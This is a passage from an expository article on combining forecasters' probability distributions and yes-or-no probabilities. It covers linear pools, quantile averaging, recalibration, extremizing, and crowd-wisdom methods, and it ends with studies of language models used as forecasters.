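Their proof uses the percentile at which the outcome falls in each forecaster's distribution. If a forecaster is calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many forecasts. The outcome's percentile in a linear pool is the average of its percentiles in the members' distributions. If tonight's low is at the 90th percentile for one forecaster and the 30th for the other, it is at the 60th for an equally weighted pool. This average varies less than the members' percentiles do, unless those percentiles always match. So too many outcomes fall near the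 middle of the pool's distribution, which shows that it is too wide.

The effect is large for two calibrated forecasters with independent errors. If two independent numbers are each spread evenly from 0 to 100, their average lies between 25 and 75 about 75% of the time, so the pool's 50% intervals contain 75% of outcomes.

The extra width can help when forecasters are overconfident. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals for two equally good forecasters with bell-shaped errors. In the overconfident case, both state a standard deviation of 1, but their errors have a standard deviation of 1.5.

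| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Either forecaster alone | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Multiplying densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 90% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| Calibrated | 0.8 | 90% | 93% | 92% | 78% |
| Overconfident | 0 | 73% | 94% | 88% | 73% |
| Overconfident | 0.8 | 73% | 79% | 75% | 59% |

The linear pool overcorrects for overconfidence when the forecasters' errors are independent, but it removes only about a third of the shortfall in coverage when the errors are highly correlated, because the forecasters rarely disagree enough to widen the pooled distribution. Multiplying the distributions gives the right coverage only when the forecasters are calibrated and their errors are independent, which is rare in practice.

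When forecasters are calibrated, quantile averaging also gives intervals that are too wide, though less so than the linear pool. Krüger shows, in a result similar to Hora's, that if each forecaster is calibrated in the strict sense that outcomes follow a distribution whenever the forecaster states it, the quantile average is not calibrated in that sense.

Checking the members' calibration first helps in choosing a method. Gneiting and Ranjan think the linear pool succeeds in many applications partly because its members are overconfident. They recommend the plain linear pool for overconfident members, and a pool that gives a narrower combined distribution for members who are already calibrated.

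### Repairing the pool

The simplest fix, the spread-adjusted pool, shrinks each forecaster's distribution around its median before pooling. For example, a factor of 0.8 reduces a standard deviation of 1°C to 0.8°C. The user picks the factor that would have worked best on past forecasts. The adjustment can narrow a pool that is too wide, but it can't correct forecasts that are all much too warm, because it doesn't move their medians.

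The beta-transformed pool adjusts the pooled probabilities instead. It takes the pool's probability x that the outcome will be below some value and replaces it with a number from an S-shaped curve. The curve has two parameters, which the user fits to past outcomes. If both are 2, the replacement is

3x² − 2x³

This leaves 50% unchanged but lowers 5% to 0.7%, and it would lower the chance of frost in the example from 25% to 16%. It raises high probabilities by the same amounts, so 75% rises to 84%. If the two parameters differ, the curve also shifts the whole distribution up or down.

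Gneiting and Ranjan tested both repairs in a simulation with three forecasters, who each saw one piece of public information and one private piece. All three were calibrated, with standard deviations of 1.79, 1.79 and 1.73. The linear pool had a larger standard deviation, 1.94 on average, but still scored better than all three. The spread-adjusted pool (factor 0.78) had a standard deviation of 1.62 and the beta-transformed pool 1.57, and both scored better than the linear pool. Someone who knew all the information could have forecast with a standard deviation of 1, so forecasters can gain more by sharing their evidence than by sharing only their distributions.

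Gneiting and Ranjan also tested the repairs on real two-day-ahead forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. The forecasts came from eight runs of a weather model, each starting from a different weather centre's data. They turned each run into a bell curve, fitted the pools to 500 days and tested them on another 559. The linear pool's standard deviation averaged 2.15°C, compared with 1.79°C and 1.77°C for the two repaired pools. On a typical day, the linear pool gave the temperature that occurred about 3% more probability density than the best single run did, and the repaired pools gave it 5% more than the linear pool.

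The repairs made almost no difference for daily returns on the US stock market. The pool combined two models but gave 82% of the weight to the better one, so disagreement between them did little to widen the combined distribution. When there are few past outcomes to learn from, the plain pool may be the best choice despite its faults, because even one or two extra parameters can be hard to estimate.

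### Trimming and medians

Users without a record of past forecasts can narrow the pool by trimming the most extreme forecasts. Suppose five forecasters all state a standard deviation of 1°C, with means of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6°C. Their pool has a standard deviation of 2.24°C. Leaving out the coldest and warmest forecasts reduces it to 1.29°C. Leaving out the middle three instead raises it to 3.16°C, which may be useful if the forecasters are overconfident. Trimming the extremes is dangerous if one of them comes from the only forecaster who noticed a real risk.

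Taking medians is a more thorough kind of trimming. For each temperature, the user takes the median of the forecasters' probabilities that the low will be below it. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that this gives better calibration than the linear pool, which takes the mean, when the forecasters are independent and calibrated. With three such forecasters, for example, the linear pool's 50% intervals contain 86% of outcomes and the median's contain 69%, so the median's intervals are still too wide, but their excess coverage is about half as large.

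### Recalibration that changes over time

The correction a pool needs can change over time, because the pool gets wider whenever its members begin to disagree. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, correct a finished pool with a curve that they update after each outcome. In one version, a neural network also adjusts the curve to the shape of the current forecast, so the correction can respond to a wide pool before the outcome is known. In a simulation where the members suddenly began to disagree, this version improved the forecasts immediately, while the versions that learned only from past outcomes had still gained almost nothing 30 periods later.

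The results on real data were more modest. Wu and Griffin pooled 32 models' monthly forecasts of nine exchange rates, and most of the pools were already close to calibrated. None of the six corrections improved the logarithmic score significantly for any currency, and some made it significantly worse. Wu and Griffin prove that the expected gain in this score can't exceed a measure of how miscalibrated the pool was before correction. The possible gain for a nearly calibrated pool is therefore small, and errors in estimating the curve can easily outweigh it.

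Their pool of four models for US inflation, covering 1961 to 2014, needed more correction. It tended to overestimate inflation, and it failed three of the four tests of whether outcomes were spread evenly over its percentiles. After any of the six corrections, it passed all four. The continuous ranked probability score hardly changed, but a score for 95% intervals that penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them improved by up to 9%. A simple fixed curve estimated from all past outcomes gave the best logarithmic score, so most of the pool's miscalibration was probably constant over time.

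### Combining bare intervals

Forecasters often state only an interval. The obvious way to combine several is to average their lower ends and their upper ends, which amounts to quantile averaging at two percentiles. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan point out that the result can be too narrow if the intervals don't overlap, and that one very wide interval can dominate it.

They suggest treating each interval as a distribution and using the variance formula for the linear pool. An interval of one standard deviation on either side of the mean contains roughly 70% of a bell curve, so the midpoint of a 70% interval can stand for the mean and half its width for the standard deviation. The combined interval is then

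μ̄ ± √(average of the variances + variance of the means)

If two forecasters state 70% intervals of −1°C to 1°C and 2°C to 4°C, the formula gives a combined interval of −0.3°C to 3.3°C. Averaging the ends would give 0.5°C to 2.5°C, and half of that range lies outside both original intervals. The formula is an approximation. If both forecasts are bell curves, the linear pool's 70% interval is a little wider, from −0.5°C to 3.5°C, because the pooled distribution has two peaks.

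For lopsided intervals, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan offer a rule of thumb that treats each side separately. The user picks a central value and takes the root mean square of its distances to the lower ends, then does the same for the upper ends. Suppose two people forecast the cost of a project at 90 to 110 and 80 to 300, and the user picks 100 as the central value. The distances to the lower ends are 10 and 20, and their root mean square is about 16. The distances to the upper ends are 10 and 200, and their root mean square is about 142. The combined interval runs from 84 to 242, so it still includes most of the high costs that the second forecaster warned about. Averaging the ends would give 85 to 205.

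The most cautious rule is to take the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. With many forecasters, this can give a range too wide to be useful, but it may suit a small group of overconfident forecasters. Park and Budescu (2015) reanalysed intervals from earlier psychological experiments and found that several simple rules reduced people's usual overconfidence. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017) compared such rules using simulations and professionals' forecasts, and found that the best choice depended on how overconfident the forecasters were and how strongly their errors were related. The coverage table above shows that both factors have the same effect on whole distributions.

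The M4 competition was a much larger test, with 20 sets of intervals for 100,000 data series. Grushka-Cockayne and Jose (2020) found that the entrants generally estimated their uncertainty badly, and that combining their intervals improved both calibration and accuracy. Averaging the intervals' endpoints worked quite well, but taking the median of the lower endpoints and of the upper endpoints was more reliable. So was leaving out the endpoints closest to the centre before averaging, which widened the combined interval.

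### Average the probabilities or the quantiles?

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler made the best-known case for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). They prove that the quantile average has the same mean as the probability average, or linear pool, and always has the lower variance. Using forecasts of growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, they found that the quantile average did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. The second result is surprising because the quantile average is even narrower. They attribute it to the shape of the quantile average, which can be better even when the width is worse.

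Cooke (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, using data from 49 studies in which experts judged uncertain quantities. A statistical test rejected the calibration of the quantile average at the 5% level in 28 studies. It rejected the equally weighted linear pool in only 2, about as many as expected by chance if all the pools were calibrated. The quantile averages were narrower, and therefore more informative, but apparently too narrow for the experts' actual errors.

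These findings may differ partly because Cooke tested calibration alone, while a score also rewards sharpness. The experts may also have been more overconfident than the economists. If so, they would have benefited more from the width that disagreement adds to a pool.

Quantile averaging is least convincing when forecasters are confident in very different values. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives an example with two bell-curve forecasts, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the other with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal weights, the quantile average is a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.375. Its most likely value is four standard deviations from the first forecaster's mean and two from the second's, so both forecasters consider it unlikely. The linear pool keeps both peaks and has a standard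 deviation of 1.08.

The linear pool averages the forecasters' cumulative probability curves vertically, and quantile averaging averages them horizontally. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), Taylor and Meng propose a compromise, averaging at an angle in between. This always gives a lower variance than the linear pool and, under certain assumptions, a higher one than quantile averaging. The angle has to be chosen, so the method works best with a record of past forecasts to estimate it from.

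### Epidemic forecasts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams sent weekly forecasts of cases and deaths to a shared collection, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams usually submit forecasts to such hubs as lists of percentiles, which makes it easy to combine them by quantile averaging or by taking the median of the teams' values at each percentile.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) compared this median with combinations that gave more weight to teams with better records. Some forecasts were occasionally far from the reported data, and the teams that did best changed over time. They concluded that, in these conditions, an equally weighted median of all the teams' forecasts was a good choice for public health officials. Weighting teams by their records could help when some had been reliably better.

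The median is not always better than the mean, though. The NFIDD course compares the two on a simulated outbreak, with forecasts up to 14 days ahead from three models. Its score, which approximates the continuous ranked probability score, is lower for better forecasts:

| Forecast | Score | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk model | 11.9 | 86% |
| More statistical model | 11.0 | 85% |
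| More mechanistic model | 5.6 | 76% |
| Median of the three | 10.4 | 87% |
| Mean of the three | 8.4 | 88% |

The mechanistic model, which accounts for the virus running out of people to infect, was much better than the others. The other two had similar scores and probably made similar errors, so the median was often close to their forecasts, while the mean still gave the best model a third of the weight. Dropping the worst model improved the combined forecast's score to 7.0, but the course warns that this is cheating, since nobody would have known in advance which model to drop. The best model also had the worst coverage, so choosing models by calibration alone would have been a mistake here.

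This example is one simulated outbreak with three models, where a single good model can make a large difference. In a hub with dozens of teams, the median may be the better choice, because a wildly wrong forecast may be a greater danger than losing the influence of the best one.

Modellers can't rely on past scores to choose a method for combining forecasts of what would happen under a policy that nobody then adopts. Howerton and colleagues (2023) argue that in such cases the choice should depend on why the models differ. If the models represent rival views of how a disease spreads, their differences are part of the uncertainty, and the linear pool preserves them. But if the differences are more like random errors in estimating one distribution, quantile averaging reduces them.

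### From a pooled forecast to a stock order

A better combined distribution should lead to better decisions, but the gain may be small. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, pooled four forecasting models to decide how much to stock. They used daily sales for about 29,000 product lines at Walmart stores and monthly demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts. Each unsold unit cost 1 and each missing unit cost 4, 9 or 19, so the right order was the 80th, 90th or 95th percentile of demand. They compared equal weights with weights tuned on earlier data, either for accuracy or for low cost. The table shows the resulting costs:

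| Data and cost of a missing unit | Best single model | Equal weights | Weights tuned for accuracy | Weights tuned for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 4 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Walmart, 9 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Walmart, 19 | 129.1 | 124.5 | 124.9 | 121.6 |
| Spare parts, 4 | 30.8 | 35.5 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| Spare parts, 9 | 70.9 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 72.4 |
| Spare parts, 19 | 135.1 | 132.7 | 132.5 | 135.9 |

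Tuning the weights for accuracy saved almost no money compared with equal weights, and sometimes cost slightly more. For spare parts, it improved the accuracy score by 9%, but the orders depended on a single high percentile, which doesn't necessarily improve when the whole distribution does. Tuning for cost reduced costs by 1% to 9% in five of the six cases. In the sixth, it raised them by 2%, perhaps because there were only six months of data for choosing the weights and shortages were very expensive.

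The best individual model often matched or beat the pools, but it was not always the same model and could only be identified in hindsight. Pooling was most useful when a missing unit cost 19, where equal weights beat every individual model on both datasets. Orders at the 95th percentile depend on the upper tail of demand, where an individual model's mistakes are hard to spot in a short record.

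## Combining probabilities of yes-or-no events

Suppose two forecasters look at different evidence and both put tonight's chance of frost at 70%. If the chance of frost was 50% before either of them looked at anything, and their evidence is independent, the right combined forecast is 84%. This is higher than the 70% average because each forecaster has a separate reason to expect frost, and the combined forecast takes both into account.

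### Multiplying the odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 70% chance of frost means odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Odds make Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, easy to apply. Evidence that is twice as likely before a frosty night as before a frost-free one doubles the odds of frost.

A probability of 50% means odds of 1, so each forecaster's evidence must have multiplied the odds by 2.33. If their evidence is independent, both multipliers apply, and the odds become 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which is a probability of 5.44/6.44, or 84%. If both forecasters looked at the same weather map, the multiplier applies only once, and the combined forecast should stay at 70%.

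The starting probability matters too. If frost comes on only 20% of nights, the starting odds are 0.25, and it takes a multiplier of 9.33 to raise them to 2.33. Two independent pieces of evidence that strong raise the odds to 0.25 × 9.33² = 21.8, or a 96% chance. In general, if o is the starting odds and o₁ and o₂ are the two forecasters' odds,

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ / o

The table shows the result when both forecasters say 70%:

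| Chance of frost before any evidence | Combined forecast, same evidence | Combined forecast, independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 38% |

In the last row, both forecasters have found evidence against frost, and together they have enough to make it unlikely.

Averaging probabilities can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose frost comes on 30% of nights, and two forecasters each put tonight's chance at 15%. The town salts its roads when the chance of frost is above 10%, so it would salt them based on the average. But if the forecasters' evidence is independent, the chance is only 7%, and the town shouldn't salt.

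"Independent" here means that among frosty nights, one forecaster's evidence gives no clue to the other's, and that the same holds among frost-free nights. The evidence is not independent in the earlier example, where frost comes exactly when the sky is clear and the air is still, and each forecaster sees only one of the two. On a frost-free night, a clear sky rules out still air. When the sky is clear and the air is still, both forecasters state 50% and the formula gives 75%, although frost is certain.

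Forecasts alone often don't show how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Whether they saw the same flip or different ones, each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. But the combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips.

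### Why averages are too timid

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that an average of different calibrated probabilities for a single event is underconfident. It stays too close to the long-run frequency of the event, much as a linear pool of calibrated distributions is too wide. The forecasters of clear skies and still air are an example. On the quarter of nights when both state 50%, the average is 50%, but frost always comes. On the half of nights when only one of them does, the average is 25%, but frost never comes.

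Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extend the proof to forecasts of quantities and explain the reason. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing about the day always states the long-run average, and one who knows more moves further from it. Over many forecasts, someone who knew everything the group knows would move at least as far from it as the group's best-informed member. The average of the group's forecasts stays closer to the long-run average than that, and the median tends to as well.

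For example, suppose the nightly low averages 3°C over the winter. One forecaster knows only that a clear sky will lower tonight's low by 2°C, and another knows only that a cold wind will lower it by a further 2°C. Both forecast 1°C, but the best forecast counts both effects and is −1°C. The inverse-variance rule would give 1°C because it assumes that each forecast equals the true temperature plus a random error, which describes two thermometers well but not two people who each know about a different cause.

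### Log odds and extremizing

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so many methods use the log odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log odds are 0 for 50%, 0.85 for 70% and −0.85 for 30%. Averaging the log odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than averaging the probabilities does. If one forecaster says 70% and another 99%, averaging the probabilities gives 84.5%, while averaging the log odds and converting back to a probability gives 94%. Moving from 98% to 99% changes the log odds about as much as moving from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% would override everyone else's, so users have to make such forecasts slightly less extreme first.

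Averaging the log odds of two forecasts of 70% still gives 70%. To allow for evidence that the forecasters don't share, many users multiply the average by a factor d greater than 1:

log odds of combined forecast = d × average log odds

This is one form of extremizing, which moves a combined probability away from the average, towards 0 or 1. If the starting probability is 50%, d should be 1 when everyone has the same evidence, and should equal the number of forecasters when all their evidence is independent. The choice of d matters more in larger groups. If ten forecasters all say 70%, setting d to 10 gives 99.98%, which is much too high if they have all read the same news.

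In 2014, Baron and colleagues gave another reason for extremizing. Someone who should say 99% can't go much higher by mistake but can easily go lower, so random errors pull the average towards the middle.

### How far to push

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar wanted to derive the right amount of extremizing from what the forecasters know. In their model, a large number of small pieces of evidence decide the event. Some count for it and some against it, and it happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and works out the probability that the whole total is positive. In the simplest version, each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the evidence, and any two of them have a share λ of what they see in common. The factor is then

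d = g√(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = N / [1 + (N − 1)λ]

The quantity g has the same form as the number of independent forecasters that a group with correlated errors is worth. The factor d applies to a scale similar to log odds, on which a probability becomes a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (0.52 for 70%). For two forecasters who both say 70%, the formula gives these combined forecasts:

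| Share of all evidence each forecaster sees | Nothing in common | Half in common | Everything in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 76% | 70% |
| 30% | 92% | 77% | 70% |
| 45% | 99% | 79% | 70% |

If two forecasters each see 45% of the evidence and none of it overlaps, together they have seen 90% of it, so their combined forecast should be almost certain. If they share half their evidence, the combined forecast should be only a little above the average of their forecasts.

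The model's two numbers can be estimated from the forecasts for a single event, without any past outcomes, because better-informed forecasters tend to be further from 50% and forecasters with more evidence in common tend to agree more closely. However, in the coin example, two people may agree closely because they saw the same flip or because they saw two flips that came out alike. Telling these cases apart depends on the model's assumptions.

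Satopää and colleagues tested the method on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They used the second year's forecasts from 44 "superforecasters", whom the project had chosen as the top 1% of the first year's participants. The questions covered 123 possible events, such as France withdrawing at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date, and 23 of the events happened. Each event had 17 to 34 forecasts. The table splits the Brier scores into their usual parts. Lower is better for the score and for reliability, and higher is better for resolution:

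| Method | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Average log odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

The uncertainty term was 0.152 for all of them, which is also the score from always forecasting the overall frequency of 19%. The model's score was 7% lower than the average probability's. More than half of this improvement came from better calibration, as expected if the average was not extreme enough.

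Satopää and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a thorough evaluation. With only 123 events, we can't tell whether the difference of 0.005 between the model and the average log odds is due to chance. The model also assumes a starting probability of 50%, although only 19% of these events happened.

### When extremizing harms

A wrong starting probability can push the forecast in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Most extremizing methods would lower this, because it is below 50%. But the forecasters have found evidence for rain, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%. If there are two forecasters who both say 30% and their evidence is independent, the right answer is 42%, while doubling the log odds gives 16%. Satopää and Ungar therefore define extremizing as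 a move away from the long-run frequency. If b is the log odds of that frequency, the corrected formula is

log odds of combined forecast = b + d × (average log odds − b)

Extremizing also does harm when the forecasters have already shared their evidence. Satopää and colleagues report that averages from teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing. They suggest this is because team members know a lot and work together, so each forecast already includes most of what the team knows. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also needed less extremizing.

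Multiplying log odds by a factor d above 1 can also make forecasts worse when the forecasters are overconfident. Suppose two forecasters with the same evidence both say 80% for events that happen 65% of the time. Multiplying their log odds by 1.5 turns 80% into 89%, and the penalty for miscalibration in the Brier score rises from 0.023 to 0.057. A user who has past forecasts and outcomes can use them to choose d, and the best value may be below 1.

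### Confidence as a weight

People in a group often defer to whoever seems most sure. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Optimally Interacting Minds* by showing pairs of people two brief displays and asking which one contained a target with slightly higher contrast. When the two disagreed, they talked and chose an answer together. Pairs did better than their better member alone when both had similar eyesight for the task, but worse when their eyesight was very different.

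The researchers' explanation is that each person reports how strong their impression is compared with their own usual error, and the pair then adds up the two reports. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities (one divided by the standard deviation of their errors), the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂)/√2

The pair's sensitivity is higher than s₁ only if s₂ is more than √2 − 1, or 41%, of s₁. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.25, the pair gets 0.88, which is worse than the better member alone. Weighting the impressions by precision would give √(s₁² + s₂²), or 1.03. The pair falls short because the worse observer can feel just as sure as the better one and then has just as much influence. If both stated calibrated probabilities and added their log odds, the worse observer's probabilities would usually be close to 50% and have little influence.

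Koriat (2012) found in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* that people don't need to talk to get this benefit. Koriat paired people's answers after the fact and took the more confident answer each time. This beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but did worse on questions that most people got wrong, because people were more confident in the common answer whether or not it was correct.

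One such question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people are sure it is Philadelphia because that city is large and famous. People who say yes can be as confident as the minority who correctly say no, so weighting the votes by confidence doesn't correct the majority's error.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose asking people for their own answer and how they think others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

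Suppose 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital, and they predict on average that 90% will say yes. The 35% who say no know that it is a common mistake, and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%. Only 65% say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method picks it.

To see why this works, suppose people know what share of a crowd would vote yes if the answer were yes and what share would if it were no, but aren't sure which answer is correct. The share is higher if the answer is yes. Everyone who is unsure predicts a share between these two, so the average prediction is also between them. The actual share is one of the two, so the correct answer always gets more votes than the average prediction.

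Real people don't know these figures exactly, and the method fails if they are poor judges of what others believe. But in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about 21% fewer errors overall than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

The method chooses an answer and doesn't give a probability, so it wouldn't tell the town whether the chance of frost is above 10%. It also works best when some people in the crowd know something decisive, which is less common for questions about future events than for questions about state capitals.

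### Language models as forecasters

Combined forecasts from AI systems are now about as accurate as those from teams of experienced people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots in its FutureEval tournaments. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. Their lead was similarly small on events from January to May 2026, but it had been 20 points in spring 2025. The organisation that runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

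These results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from combining forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AIA Forecaster* for a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. For each question, ten separate runs of the system search the news, reason about what they find and produce a probability. A supervising model then identifies where the runs disagree and searches for more information on those points. The system uses this model's revised probability if the model has high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten runs. Finally, the system multiplies the log odds of the result by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81%. This factor comes from earlier theoretical work, so the researchers didn't have to fit it to the test questions.

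The table gives Brier scores for different versions on 498 ForecastBench questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Model picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Model reads the ten forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor with its own searches | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten runs, then √3 correction | 0.1076 |
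| Full system | 0.1076 |
| Median of superforecasters | 0.1110 |

Averaging ten runs lowered the score by about 4%. On another set of questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Averaging removes random differences between runs, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. Having a model read the ten forecasts and write its own was worse than a simple average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

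The √3 correction helped more than averaging did. The corrected average has the same score as the full system, so it is unclear whether the supervisor added anything.

Extremizing probably works here for a different reason than it does with a human crowd. Ten runs of one model share much of their evidence, so there is little unshared evidence to allow for. But Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right, and they suspect that training on human feedback causes this. Extremizing corrects such hedging even in a single forecast.

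The full system's score was slightly better than the superforecasters', but the difference was not statistically significant. The same correction can also improve human forecasts. When the researchers applied it to the superforecasters' forecasts, using the factor that gave them the best score, the system still scored better.

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. On 1,610 harder forecasts, the AIA system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about two-thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106. On 76 easier questions, the system did better than the market (0.075 against 0.097), and adding the market price didn't help.

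### Combining different models

Different models' errors are often no more varied than those of repeated runs of one model. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts on Metaculus questions. The best combinations used models that were accurate but different from each other. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other leading models.

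*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) reports that which models are combined can matter more than how many, but that choosing the most dissimilar models doesn't consistently help. A model can differ from the others simply because its forecasts are bad.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion between models improved accuracy in groups of different models, but not in groups made up of copies of one model. It also reports that giving each model different evidence kept the models from copying each other and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. Both findings fit the partial-information account, in which a group gains from information its members don't already have in common.

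Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They took forecasts by 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench and sorted them into 16 overlapping groups, so that all members of a group had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions or parts of questions. In each group, they combined pairs of models that were less accurate than the group's best model. They used half of the data to fit weights and the other half to test them:

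| | Simple average | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Groups where at least one pair matched or beat the best model | 8 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Share of all 1,121 pairs that did so | 6% | 28% |
| Share of pairs that did at least as well as both members | 66% | 96% |

The first row makes combining look better than it is. There were about 70 pairs per group on average, and the researchers identified the successful ones from the test results, so some may have succeeded by luck. The second row is more relevant to someone who has to choose a pair in advance. Even with fitted weights, most pairs of weaker models did not match the best model.

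Fitting the weights clearly helped, but part of the gain may not come from combining forecasts. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can also correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low. Peng and colleagues report that correcting single models in this way doesn't generally explain the gains. The random split could also put parts of the same question in both halves of the data, which may have made the fitted weights look better than they would on new questions.

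Combining more than two models made little difference. The number of groups with at least one successful combination was 11 with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

### Leaked answers

Tests on past events can overstate how well language models forecast, because a model may have seen the outcome during training or may find it in a search. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their system's search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they removed every suspicious result, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so leaks probably don't explain the system's accuracy.

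They had a much larger effect in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026). Douven asked 15 models, which couldn't search the internet, for probabilities on 254 questions from a play-money prediction market. On the main set of 208 questions, the average forecast had a Brier score of 0.254 for the ten large commercial models and 0.345 for the five small ones. But many of those events had happened before some of the models finished training. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, so most of the large models' advantage disappeared.

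Douven then tested ways of combining all 15 models on these 94 questions, fitting the weights to 160 older ones:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Average probability | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always stating 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression (fitted weights on the 15 forecasts) | 0.241 |

Douven concludes that fitted weights can make a crowd's combined forecast more accurate by using differences between the models' errors. The weights partly support this, since they were larger for models whose errors were less correlated with the others' and had almost no relation to each model's accuracy. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights.

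But always forecasting 50% would have scored better than everything in the table except the logistic regression, and almost as well as the regression. The average forecast was on the right side of 50% only 51% of the time. Its poor score suggests that it was often far from 50% without good reason, so much of the gain from fitted weights may have come from making the forecasts less extreme.

The same doubt applies to a simple formula Douven found, which scored 0.243 using only the difference between two models' probabilities. Its result always lies between 27% and 73%, so it can never be badly overconfident. Douven also derived it from data that included about half of the 94 test questions.

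These overconfident forecasts needed the opposite of the correction that helped the AIA system. For both the large and the small models, averaging the log odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence, did worse than averaging the probabilities. Searching may explain the difference from the AIA system, which scored 0.100 with searches and 0.361 without them on 64 questions that were still open when it made its forecasts. If none of the models has seen recent news, combining their forecasts can't make up for that.

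People trading on the market did much better than the models. On the date the most recent models' training ended, market prices had a Brier score of 0.132 on the main set of questions, compared with 0.266 for the average of all 15 models. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median of 12 language models was about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people. Douven argues that the results don't conflict, because the people in the crowd each made a forecast at one point in time, while traders react to news and to each other.

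### When the best model wins

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided leaks by using events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. They had 20 language models compare 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, two at a time, and used the comparisons to rank the projects by each model's expectation of success. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The best of three human investors reached 0.45, and the combined judgments of 346 managers reached 0.19.

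Combining rankings rarely helped. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Combining all 20 models also did worse than Gemini. The main exception was combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which had a correlation of 0.71 on its own. Together they reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

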